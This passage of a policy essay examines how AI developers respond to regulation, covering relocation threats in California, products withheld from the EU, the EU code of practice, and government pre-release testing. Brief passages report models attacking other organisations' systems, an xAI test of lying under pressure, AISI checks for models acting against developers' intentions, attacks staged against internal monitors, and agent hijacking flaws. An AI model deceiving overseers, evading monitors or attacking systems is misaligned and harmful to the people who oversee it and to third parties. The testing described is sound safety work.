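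In an October call, Altman told Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, that he wanted OpenAI to stay, and that he would neither leave the state nor sue it even if Bonta blocked the restructuring. Bonta had been ready to file his own lawsuit. Asianet Newsable, relaying the Wall Street Journal's account, also reported that OpenAI had spent months presenting itself as the economic heart of California, subtly reminding officials what they might lose.

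OpenAI's written promise to stay in California is weaker than its spoken one. In the memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October, OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both its nonprofit and its new for-profit company in the state, subject to the directors' duties to each. OpenAI could still move either headquarters out of California if the nonprofit gave 21 days' notice before consenting to the move.

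Bonta won concessions from OpenAI over its restructuring, but he did not impose the strictest terms proposed. The memorandum lets a safety committee of the nonprofit's board halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee already had the power to halt releases, so Bonta mainly secured its continuation. The memorandum also bars the for-profit company's directors from considering shareholders' interests in safety and security decisions. A coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits had wanted Bonta to make OpenAI hand its assets to an independent charity. One of its members, Orson Aguilar, told CalMatters (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025) that the deal reflected a corporation's tremendous influence. Bonta may have decided against the coalition's demand because he feared losing OpenAI, but it is equally possible that he thought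 he might lose in court.

The clearest claim that such threats work came two weeks later in the Los Angeles Times. Wong (2025), in *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS*, reported that California's tech companies had threatened that year to leave if politicians didn't back down from restrictive AI rules. Activists said the tactic appeared to have worked, because some politicians had weakened or scrapped safeguards. Her main example was AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

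Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, writing that the bill might unintentionally keep minors from using AI at all and from learning to use it safely. The industry's public campaign also focused on students rather than relocation, with advertisements by groups such as TechNet telling voters that students would fall behind. But PYMNTS's *Newsom Veto Signals Growing Caution on Implementing AI Regulations* (2025) attributed the veto to fear that companies would leave, and reported that the companies had warned they might relocate their headquarters and make new investments elsewhere. A governor who yielded to that warning would have little reason to admit it. The activists' explanation is therefore plausible but unproven, and it concerns a bill on child safety, where the companies' costs and the public's sympathies differ from those in a dispute over frontier models.

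### Why a doubtful threat can still work

The state's budget explains why a governor might take these threats seriously even if he thought most were bluffs. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (2026), income tax withholding linked to the AI boom at companies such as Apple, Nvidia and Alphabet came to an estimated $10bn, or about 3% of the state's roughly $320bn budget. "Where do you think this money comes from?" Newsom asked an interviewer. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, called the revenue the "lone bright spot" in its forecast.

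If the governor believes there is just a one-in-twenty chance that a bill will drive away companies responsible for a fifth of that $10bn, the expected loss is still $100m a year. The state's schools and services would bear that loss, while a lower risk of catastrophe would not appear in any budget and would mostly protect people outside California. The governor may therefore veto the bill even though he thinks the companies will almost certainly stay. The companies lose almost nothing by repeating the threat. Catherine Bracy, whose nonprofit TechEquity campaigns for AI safeguards, called it "the ace up their sleeves" and said they use it often.

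The $10bn deserves less weight when the subject is frontier safety, for two reasons. First, of the three companies named, only Alphabet, which owns Google, is a frontier developer. Nvidia sells chips and would have little reason to leave a state for regulating the companies that buy them. Second, the money comes mostly from tax on employees' pay, which California collects because the employees work there. A company that moved its registered headquarters to Texas but left its researchers in San Francisco would take little of that money with it. Tesla, which industry lobbyists cite as part of a corporate exodus, moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021 but still makes cars in California.

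In January 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce warned that overly restrictive rules could "easily push the AI industry out of California", but it was again talking about minors' access to chatbots. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1064, planned to reintroduce her bill anyway. Meta had put $20m into a political fund focused on AI in the state, and OpenAI was preparing its own ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. The companies would have had little reason to do either if they were close to leaving.

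### Products withheld from European users

Companies have often withheld individual products. Most of the known AI cases come from Europe, and in several of them a regulator stopped the product before the company had decided whether to withhold it.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A security fault had exposed some ChatGPT users' messages and payment details, and the authority also objected to the lack of age checks and the use of personal data in training. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March, the same day it was showing the Commission the product's safety features. Service returned on 28 April. By then, Fox Business reported, OpenAI had explained how it used data for training, given users in the EU a form for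 objecting to that use, and added an age check for new accounts.

Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 and extended it in May to about 180 countries, none of them in the EU. In June the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google in Europe, said that the company had not yet given it enough information about privacy, and Google postponed a launch planned for that week. Bard reached the EU on 13 July. Google had agreed to more transparency and more control for users, and it promised the regulator a follow-up report.

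Meta AI, an assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took much longer to reach Europe. It launched in the United States in September 2023. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta responded by shelving the European launch, saying that an assistant without local data would be second-rate. The assistant arrived in March 2025, nine months after Meta shelved it and almost 18 months after the American launch. It had fewer features and had not been trained on European users' data. Meta started training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after changing its notices and making it easier to object.

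In July 2024 Meta also said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment. When the first of them came out in September, the license gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could still use other companies' products built on the models. Meta put the same exclusion in the license for Llama 4 in April 2025. No regulator had banned the models, so this is the clearest case of a frontier developer choosing to keep a model from a market because of that market's rules. The dispute was again mainly about privacy, especially whether Meta could train on Europeans' posts. Meta kept releasing text-only models in Europe, and the exclusion did little to stop Europeans from getting the multimodal ones, since anyone could copy the weights once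 they were online.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek refused a mild request for information from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, where it stored the data and whether it used them for training. The next day the DeepSeek app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. But DeepSeek had no offices and little revenue in Europe to protect, and Italians could keep using its main models without the app because it had published their weights.

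Competition law has had similar effects. Apple, which is not a frontier developer, withheld its AI features for the iPhone from the EU in June 2024. It cited the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open their systems to competitors. Apple released the features there in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch.

None of these disputes was about catastrophic risk, and in most of them the companies did not refuse to comply. In Italy and Ireland, the companies launched after meeting regulators' demands, which took time and some redesign. If a safety rule required tests before release, a delay of a few weeks or months would be the rule working as intended and should not count as a developer withdrawing cooperation. The Llama exclusion fits premise 2 better, because Meta faced an uncertain legal cost and preferred to give up the users. Even so, it would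 be a poor precedent for responding to frontier-safety rules, because keeping a dangerous model out of one market does not protect the people there if the developer releases it everywhere else.

### Three exits from outside AI

Companies do sometimes leave. On 12 January 2010 Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, after hackers in China had attacked its systems and tried to read the email of human rights activists. It said this might mean closing google.cn. The Chinese government did not give way, and on 22 March Google began sending users of google.cn to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. It kept some research and advertising staff in the country, but its search engine has never returned to the mainland. China then provided only a small part of Google's revenue, and Google trailed a local competitor, Baidu, so leaving cost it little at the time, but it gave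 up the chance to grow with the market. In 2018 it was working on a censored search app for China, which it later abandoned.

Facebook, now Meta, used a short withdrawal to change a planned law in Australia. The government was about to pass a code that would have forced large platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers and to accept an arbitrator's decision if talks failed. On 18 February 2021 Facebook blocked all news on its Australian service, and also took down pages of health departments and emergency services. Five days later the government agreed to amendments requiring ministers to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers, and to give notice, before applying the code to it. Parliament passed the amended law on 25 February, and Facebook restored news the next day, eight days after the block began. Google had threatened in January to withdraw its search engine from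 Australia, which would have cost Google much more than the news block cost Facebook, but it signed deals with publishers instead.

Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada on 1 August, and the government did not exempt the company. The block was still in place two years later. Meta pays Canadian publishers nothing under the law, which applies only to platforms that carry news. Google had also threatened to remove Canadian news, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay a fixed C$100m a year, which was more predictable than what it might otherwise have owed under the law.

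The two companies responded differently to the same Canadian law, and their responses fit the participation constraint well. By Meta's estimate, news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so the company could drop it and keep nearly all its users. A search engine would be much worse without news. Meta may also have wanted to discourage other countries from copying the law.

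For frontier developers, this suggests that the product they might withdraw predicts their behavior better than the tone of the threat. Meta could keep one model out of the EU at little cost, just as it could remove news in Canada. Withdrawing ChatGPT from the EU would have been more like Google withdrawing search. Google threatened to do that in Australia, but did it only in a market that brought it little money.

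| Case | Demand | Threat or withdrawal | Carried out? | Concession won? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, EU, 2023 | Draft AI Act, including copyright disclosure | Cease operating if unable to comply | No; reversed in two days | None from the threat; earlier lobbying coincided with several changes |
| AI companies, California, 2024 | SB 1047, on catastrophic harm | Leave the state | No | Governor vetoed the bill; role of the threat unclear |
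| OpenAI, California, 2025 | Charity-law conditions on restructuring | Reported internal talk of leaving | No; OpenAI promised to stay | Restructuring went ahead with conditions; role of the threat unclear |
| Tech companies, California, 2025 | AB 1064, on chatbots for minors | Relocate or invest elsewhere | No | Governor vetoed the bill; activists credit the threat |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2023 | Privacy order under the GDPR | ChatGPT blocked | Yes, for four weeks | No; OpenAI made changes |
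| Google, EU, 2023 | Privacy information for the Irish regulator | Bard delayed | Yes, for nearly four months | No; Google made changes |
| Meta, EU, 2024–25 | Pause in training on Europeans' posts | Meta AI delayed | Yes, for nine months after the pause | No clear one; Meta changed its notices and objection process |
| Meta, EU, from July 2024 | Uncertain privacy rules on training | Multimodal Llama models withheld | Yes; still excluded in April 2025 | No clear one |
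| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Questions about personal data | App removed and jurisdiction denied | Yes | No; the regulator issued an order |
| Apple, EU, 2024–25 | Competition duties | AI features delayed | Yes, for about five months | No clear one |
| Google, China, 2010 | Censorship of search results | Close the mainland search site | Yes; never reversed | No |
| Facebook, Australia, 2021 | Payment for news | News blocked | Yes, for eight days | Yes; amendments to the code |
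| Meta, Canada, from 2023 | Payment for news | News blocked | Yes; still in place two years later | No amendment, but Meta avoids paying |

In all four cases where AI or tech companies threatened or discussed leaving a large market altogether, they stayed. But in three of the four, the authorities vetoed the bill or reached a deal before the companies had to choose, so those cases show little about whether the companies would have left. Companies that did withdraw something usually gave up one product or a small line of business. Australia is the only case in the table where a withdrawal clearly changed a law, and it did so within a week, while the bill was still before Parliament.

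SB 1047 is also the only rule in the table aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. In September 2025 California enacted a milder law that requires AI developers to disclose their safety protocols, and no frontier developer left. In 2026, up to early October, no frontier developer appears to have left a jurisdiction, or publicly threatened to, over a rule of this kind. This is weak evidence of how developers would respond to stricter rules, because few governments have proposed any that would burden a developer much more than California's does.

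## Meta's and xAI's refusals to sign

In July 2025, soon after the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only one of its three chapters. The drafting was over, so neither company could hope to improve the wording by refusing. Their refusals are therefore better evidence of what they would accept than a threat made while legislators are still negotiating.

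### What signing involved

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with comments from developers, researchers and campaign groups. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and all five frontier developers have trained models above that level.

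The transparency chapter mostly requires documentation. A signatory records how it built each model, keeps the record up to date, and passes relevant information to regulators and to companies that build on the model. According to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), the copyright chapter requires a signatory to adopt a copyright policy, respect rights holders' instructions not to copy their work, try to stop its model from reproducing protected material, and handle complaints. Mint's *EU unveils recommendations to rein in powerful AI models* adds that a signatory should keep known piracy websites out of its training data.

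The safety chapter is much more demanding. A signatory must first write a safety framework that explains how it will test its models, what level of risk it would find unacceptable and what it would do at that level. It must then assess each model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before release, it must send the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. After release, the company must report serious incidents, within two days if a model has severely disrupted critical infrastructure and within fifteen days if it has seriously harmed someone's health.

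The European Commission offers companies that sign the code of practice less administrative work and more legal certainty. Signatories also expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act, and the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it must show its compliance by other means.

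A refusal to sign is therefore only limited evidence about premise 2, the claim that developers withdraw cooperation as demands get stricter. Suppose following the code would cost a company $50m a year and the cheapest other way of satisfying the Act would cost $40m. By refusing, the company saves $10m and gives up some legal convenience, and the public loses only the difference between the two sets of precautions. The company could refuse just to save the $10m, even if it would readily have paid the $50m if the law required it.

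### How the drafts changed

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text came out about two months late. The most disputed change concerned which risks a company had to assess. The first draft listed six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, only the four risks above were compulsory, and companies only had to consider assessing wider risks, such as those to fundamental rights. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission. The final text partly reversed the change. Signatories have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but only the four are compulsory for every model.

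The copyright chapter also became milder. Under the March draft, companies were to check whether datasets they obtained from others complied with copyright, but the final code has no such measure. It kept the requirement for outside evaluators, with its exceptions, although this was among the costlier demands and the AI Act doesn't clearly require it.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, said in April 2025 that large technology companies had heavily influenced the process and weakened the code. Model providers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the text, Mint reported. But when the Commission published the code, its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, invited companies to sign it, describing it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their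 needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

Virkkunen's words suggest that the Commission wanted a text companies would accept, as one would expect for a voluntary code. They don't show that anyone changed a particular provision in exchange for a signature. Drafts also change because the first version is vague or unworkable, and one change, the partial return of fundamental rights, went against what the companies wanted.

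If the drafters did soften the code to win signatures, the results were mixed. Meta refused the softened version anyway, and xAI rejected the copyright chapter even after the experts had removed one of its more burdensome measures. The changes are more likely to have won over Google, which criticised the drafts in February 2025 and signed in the summer. Even then, Google said it was worried that the code could slow Europe's use of AI, depart from EU copyright law and expose trade secrets. Outsiders can't tell whether Google signed because of the changes or because it decided that signing was less burdensome than refusing.

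### Who signed

The first list of signatories had some 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, and listed xAI separately for the safety chapter. A few small firms had dropped off the list and others had joined, but no frontier developer had left. Of the five frontier developers, three had signed the whole code, xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had signed none of it.

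Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," wrote Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, in a LinkedIn post quoted by Kroet (2025) in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) also reported. He added that the code would slow the development of advanced AI in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on it.

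Kaplan's claim about scope is at least arguable. The Act requires companies to evaluate models that carry systemic risk, but its main text doesn't require outside testing, while the code generally does. But xAI signed only part of the code, so a company that objected only to outside testing could have signed the other two chapters. Meta's published reasons don't explain why it also rejected a form for documenting its models. Its practice of publishing model weights isn't a sufficient explanation either, because Mistral also publishes weights and it signed.

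Meta also had other disputes with the EU. It was already withholding its multimodal Llama models from the EU over privacy rules, and the Commission had fined it €200m in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act. The US administration was also attacking the code, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so Meta could expect support at home for refusing. Meta may have objected more to European regulation in general than to anything in the code.

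xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July. "xAI supports AI safety," it wrote, in a statement carried by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It called other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation and described the copyright provisions as overreach. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) pointed out that companies declining to sign would miss out on the legal certainty that the code offers.

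xAI's choice is difficult to reconcile with a simple version of premise 2. It accepted the chapter with outside testing, incident deadlines and reports before release, and refused the two that consist largely of documentation and copyright policy. If developers mainly refused what was expensive or slow, xAI should have done the opposite. It apparently cared more about what a demand concerned, in this case training data, than about how much work it involved. One qualification is that xAI may have expected to satisfy the safety chapter cheaply, and its earlier safety record gives some reason to suspect so.

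### Whether others followed Meta

Meta's refusal could have led its competitors to refuse too if they had feared bearing costs that Meta avoided. OpenAI had already said it would sign, but Google and Anthropic had not stated their positions when Meta refused, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Both signed within two weeks. Microsoft's president told Reuters on the day of Meta's announcement that his company would probably sign, and it did.

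xAI was the only frontier developer to decide after Meta and refuse anything. It might have been bolder because Meta had gone first, but its separate objection to the copyright rules, and its acceptance of the chapter most costly to follow, suggest that it made its own choice. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek hadn't signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. DeepSeek had already denied that European law applied to it, six months before Meta's refusal.

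Meta's refusal probably did little damage because the Act applied to Meta anyway. Competitors that signed still faced a rival bound by the same law, though Meta was free to comply differently. One refusal could more easily undo a purely voluntary agreement, such as a promise to delay releases.

A developer could also strongly oppose the rules and still sign the code. Mistral had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act, a request backed by nearly 50 large companies, including Airbus and ASML. It signed after the Commission refused. Mistral kept its lobbying separate from its compliance, so a developer's complaints about a rule are a poor guide to whether it will cooperate.

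### Both companies' records under milder promises

If Meta and xAI refused the code because it was strict, they should have complied better with easier requests. In May 2024 both joined fourteen other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. No regulator would check compliance, but each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to say at what point a risk would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

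Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would stop developing any model at the "critical" risk level, and not release any model at the "high" level, until it had reduced the risk. A model counted as critical only if it would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes Meta had described, so even a very helpful model might not qualify if an attacker could do the same thing with other tools.

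Meta's framework did not cover loss of control or harmful manipulation, two of the four dangers in the EU's safety chapter, so Meta would have had to widen the framework to sign that chapter. Kaplan did not mention this, but it may have been part of what he meant by measures that went too far.

xAI published a draft on 10 February, just in time for the summit. The draft applied to future models that the company wasn't yet developing, so it placed no limits on the ones xAI was selling. xAI promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline in May and published the final version on 20 August. It covered both malicious use and loss of control, which made it closer in scope to the EU chapter than Meta's framework was.

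Some of xAI's tests had lenient limits. For dangerous biological and chemical questions, xAI said it would release a system only if it answered fewer than one in 20. For loss of control, it relied partly on a test of whether a model lies under pressure, and it accepted any rate of lying below one half. Because the company chose both the test and the limit, it could formally meet its Seoul promise without making its models much safer.

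The release of Grok 4, xAI's leading model that summer, also shows that a signature can be a poor guide to a developer's practice. xAI released the model on 9 July 2025 without publishing any safety test results, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission. Three weeks later, xAI signed a chapter that requires developers to send the regulator a safety report before release. It published a short report on Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the model's release.

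Outside graders ranked both companies low in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, publishes an index in which experts grade developers' safety practices. Meta got an F and xAI a D− in December 2024. Both got a D in July 2025 and again in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that also favours stronger enforcement, rated companies' risk management in July 2025 and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

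These grades depend on judgments about which practices matter, and both organisations have a view on policy. Still, both rated the two companies as weak before anyone asked them to follow the EU code. The grades don't show that signatories were consistently more responsible than refusers. In SaferAI's ratings, Meta scored slightly above Google, though Google soon signed the whole code and Meta refused all of it. xAI came last shortly before it accepted the safety chapter.

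### A delay and three lawsuits in 2026

Meta has since taken at least one precaution that, by its own account, nobody required. On 15 September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Muse as an AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent.

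Zuckerberg used the delay to argue against the coordinated slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed three days earlier. He wrote that Meta hadn't asked its competitors to wait first, and that each company had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. He also praised outside evaluators and said Meta already used them in several areas. His account is the only evidence that Meta delayed for safety, and companies postpone products for many reasons. But if his account is accurate, Meta was willing to accept months of delay, which could easily cost more than the code's paperwork, as long as it made the decision itself.

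That would support premise 2 in one sense. A demand can be strict because it reduces a company's control over its own decisions, and Meta may value that control more than money or time. A regulator could then lose Meta's signature over an obligation that requires little of either, and still see the company take a precaution that requires much more. Removing tests from the code would do little to win over a company whose real objection was to answering to the Commission.

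xAI has spent 2026 fighting state laws in court. Its first target was California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train their systems, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted work. xAI argued that this would reveal trade secrets, take its property without compensation and violate its freedom of speech. In early March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its trade secrets too vaguely, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, which adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing. Extracts from the ruling in Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that the judge saw the summaries as information for consumers choosing between products, not as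 an attempt to control what models produce.

xAI appealed. The judges who heard the case on 18 November appeared sceptical of its arguments, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted.

In April xAI sued Colorado over SB 205, a law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. The company claimed that obeying the law would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model" (quoted in National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, 2026). The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general soon agreed not to enforce the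 law until the court had considered xAI's request to suspend it. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower law that replaced most of the old duties with notices to consumers. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

xAI got much of what it wanted in Colorado, but the lawsuit deserves only part of the credit. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026), companies and even some consumer advocates had criticised the law since its adoption, legislators had already postponed it once, and the new version followed proposals from a working group that the governor had set up the previous autumn. The federal government's support must also have made the state's position harder. A developer that sued without such an ally might have gained much less.

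The third case concerns Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. The Justice Department again supported xAI, and in August a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Few people would call such a ban an extreme demand, although a company can object to how a reasonable ban defines the tools it covers.

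The three laws require xAI to disclose information about its data or restrict what its products do, and none deals mainly with catastrophic risk. The company's objections to California's law closely resemble its reasons for rejecting the EU's copyright chapter. It has been more welcoming to rules on catastrophic harm. Elon Musk supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, and xAI signed the EU's safety chapter a year later.

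### Strict demands or most demands

| Request | Could a regulator enforce it? | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | Signed | Not a signatory; the company was new |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | Signed | Signed |
| Safety framework by February 2025 | No | Published on time | Draft on time; final version in August |
| EU safety chapter, 2025 | Yes, through the AI Act | Refused | Signed |
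| EU transparency and copyright chapters, 2025 | Yes, through the AI Act | Refused | Refused |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Signed | Signed |

Meta signed every promise in the table that no regulator could enforce and refused everything connected to a law. It may object to enforcement, or it may object to the EU, which made all the enforceable requests in the table and with which Meta had other disputes. Meta's response to an enforceable American safety rule would help show which explanation is right. In either case, a drafter who wanted Meta's signature would have had to weaken the code's connection to the law and give up much of the code's value.

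xAI doesn't refuse everything either, and its objections don't follow strictness. It resists demands about training data and about what Grok may produce, however modest, and accepts demanding safety terms. Its weakness is in carrying them out. A government that asked xAI for less on safety would probably have gained nothing, because xAI was willing to sign the stronger text. It would have done better to make the promises more specific and check whether the company kept them.

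### What refusal has cost

Until 2 August 2026, the Commission could do little to a company that ignored the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue was about $200bn in 2025, so its maximum would be around $6bn. The EU can also cut off a company's access to its market, as KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported. That power matters most when obeying a rule would cost a company more than the largest fine.

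These penalties are for breaking the Act, and refusing to sign the code doesn't by itself break it. Companies also have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025, including Meta's Llama 4, comply with the Act. Meta has no such extension for Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, wherever it offers that model in the EU.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent two sets of formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the first set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received it. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.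 The Commission named no recipients of either set. In October it was still reviewing replies and had found no violation, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Meta or xAI may well have received one of these requests, but so may companies that signed. The first developers publicly named as facing questions under the Act, OpenAI and Anthropic, were both signatories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked them for more information about recent incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations' systems. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. No formal proceeding under the AI Act against Meta or xAI appears to have become public by late November.

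So far, refusing to sign seems to have done Meta little harm beyond the loss of convenience. The Commission had said that companies outside the code would face stricter checks, but there was no public sign of this in its first months of enforcement. It has reasons to start carefully. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office was still hiring 38 more people to monitor companies, and that President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American firms after it decided to fine Google €890m under a competition law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November, several campaign groups urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

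Both companies have also faced scrutiny under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of Musk's social network X after users used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reported that in December the Commission asked Meta, Apple and Google how they were protecting users from tools that make such images. Google received this request even though it had signed the full code, which Meta had refused to sign.

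## Access given to government testers

The main support for Premise 1, that oversight needs things developers can refuse to provide, is the access developers voluntarily give British and American government testers. If developers punish governments that push too hard, that access should shrink after testers ask for more or publish findings a company dislikes.

### From the Bletchley pledge to joint tests

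At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that leading developers and governments would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute a model before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, the most powerful model available to the public. In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute took this as a sign that voluntary agreements were starting to break down. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that a committee of MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused such access.

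The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), gave a more hopeful account in May 2024, writing that it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies since the Bletchley summit. Both accounts can be true if that model was Google's.

The three companies were slow to keep a mild promise, which is different from withdrawing something they already provided. Their explanations had little to do with how much the institute asked for. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to separate tests in every country and said that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Clegg's complaint is closer to premise 2, since repeating tests takes time, but a shorter British test would still have been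 an additional test.

Access then grew without any new law. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release and to collaborate with it on safety research, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and AISI published posts on the tests in November and December 2024. So within eight months of Politico's report, two of the three companies were giving the British institute what they had promised at Bletchley. The practical difficulties Clark cited explain the delay better than an objection in principle.

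In 2025 testers began to examine models' security as well as their dangerous abilities. The American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. It found two security flaws that an attacker could combine with other tricks to take control of the agent's session, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI disclosed the flaws in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), where it also wrote that it had recently expanded the partnership. But OpenAI wanted to know about these flaws, since it could fix them before criminals found them.

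AISI's access also widened well beyond what Sunak announced in 2023. In November 2025 it reported on whether a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed signs of acting against its developer's intentions. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind that December and began working with Microsoft in May 2026 on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience. By July 2026 it was staging attacks to find weaknesses in the internal monitors that frontier developers use to watch their own models. AISI has announced no similar partnership with Meta or xAI, although it may have arrangements it doesn't publicise.

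### The August report and the models that followed

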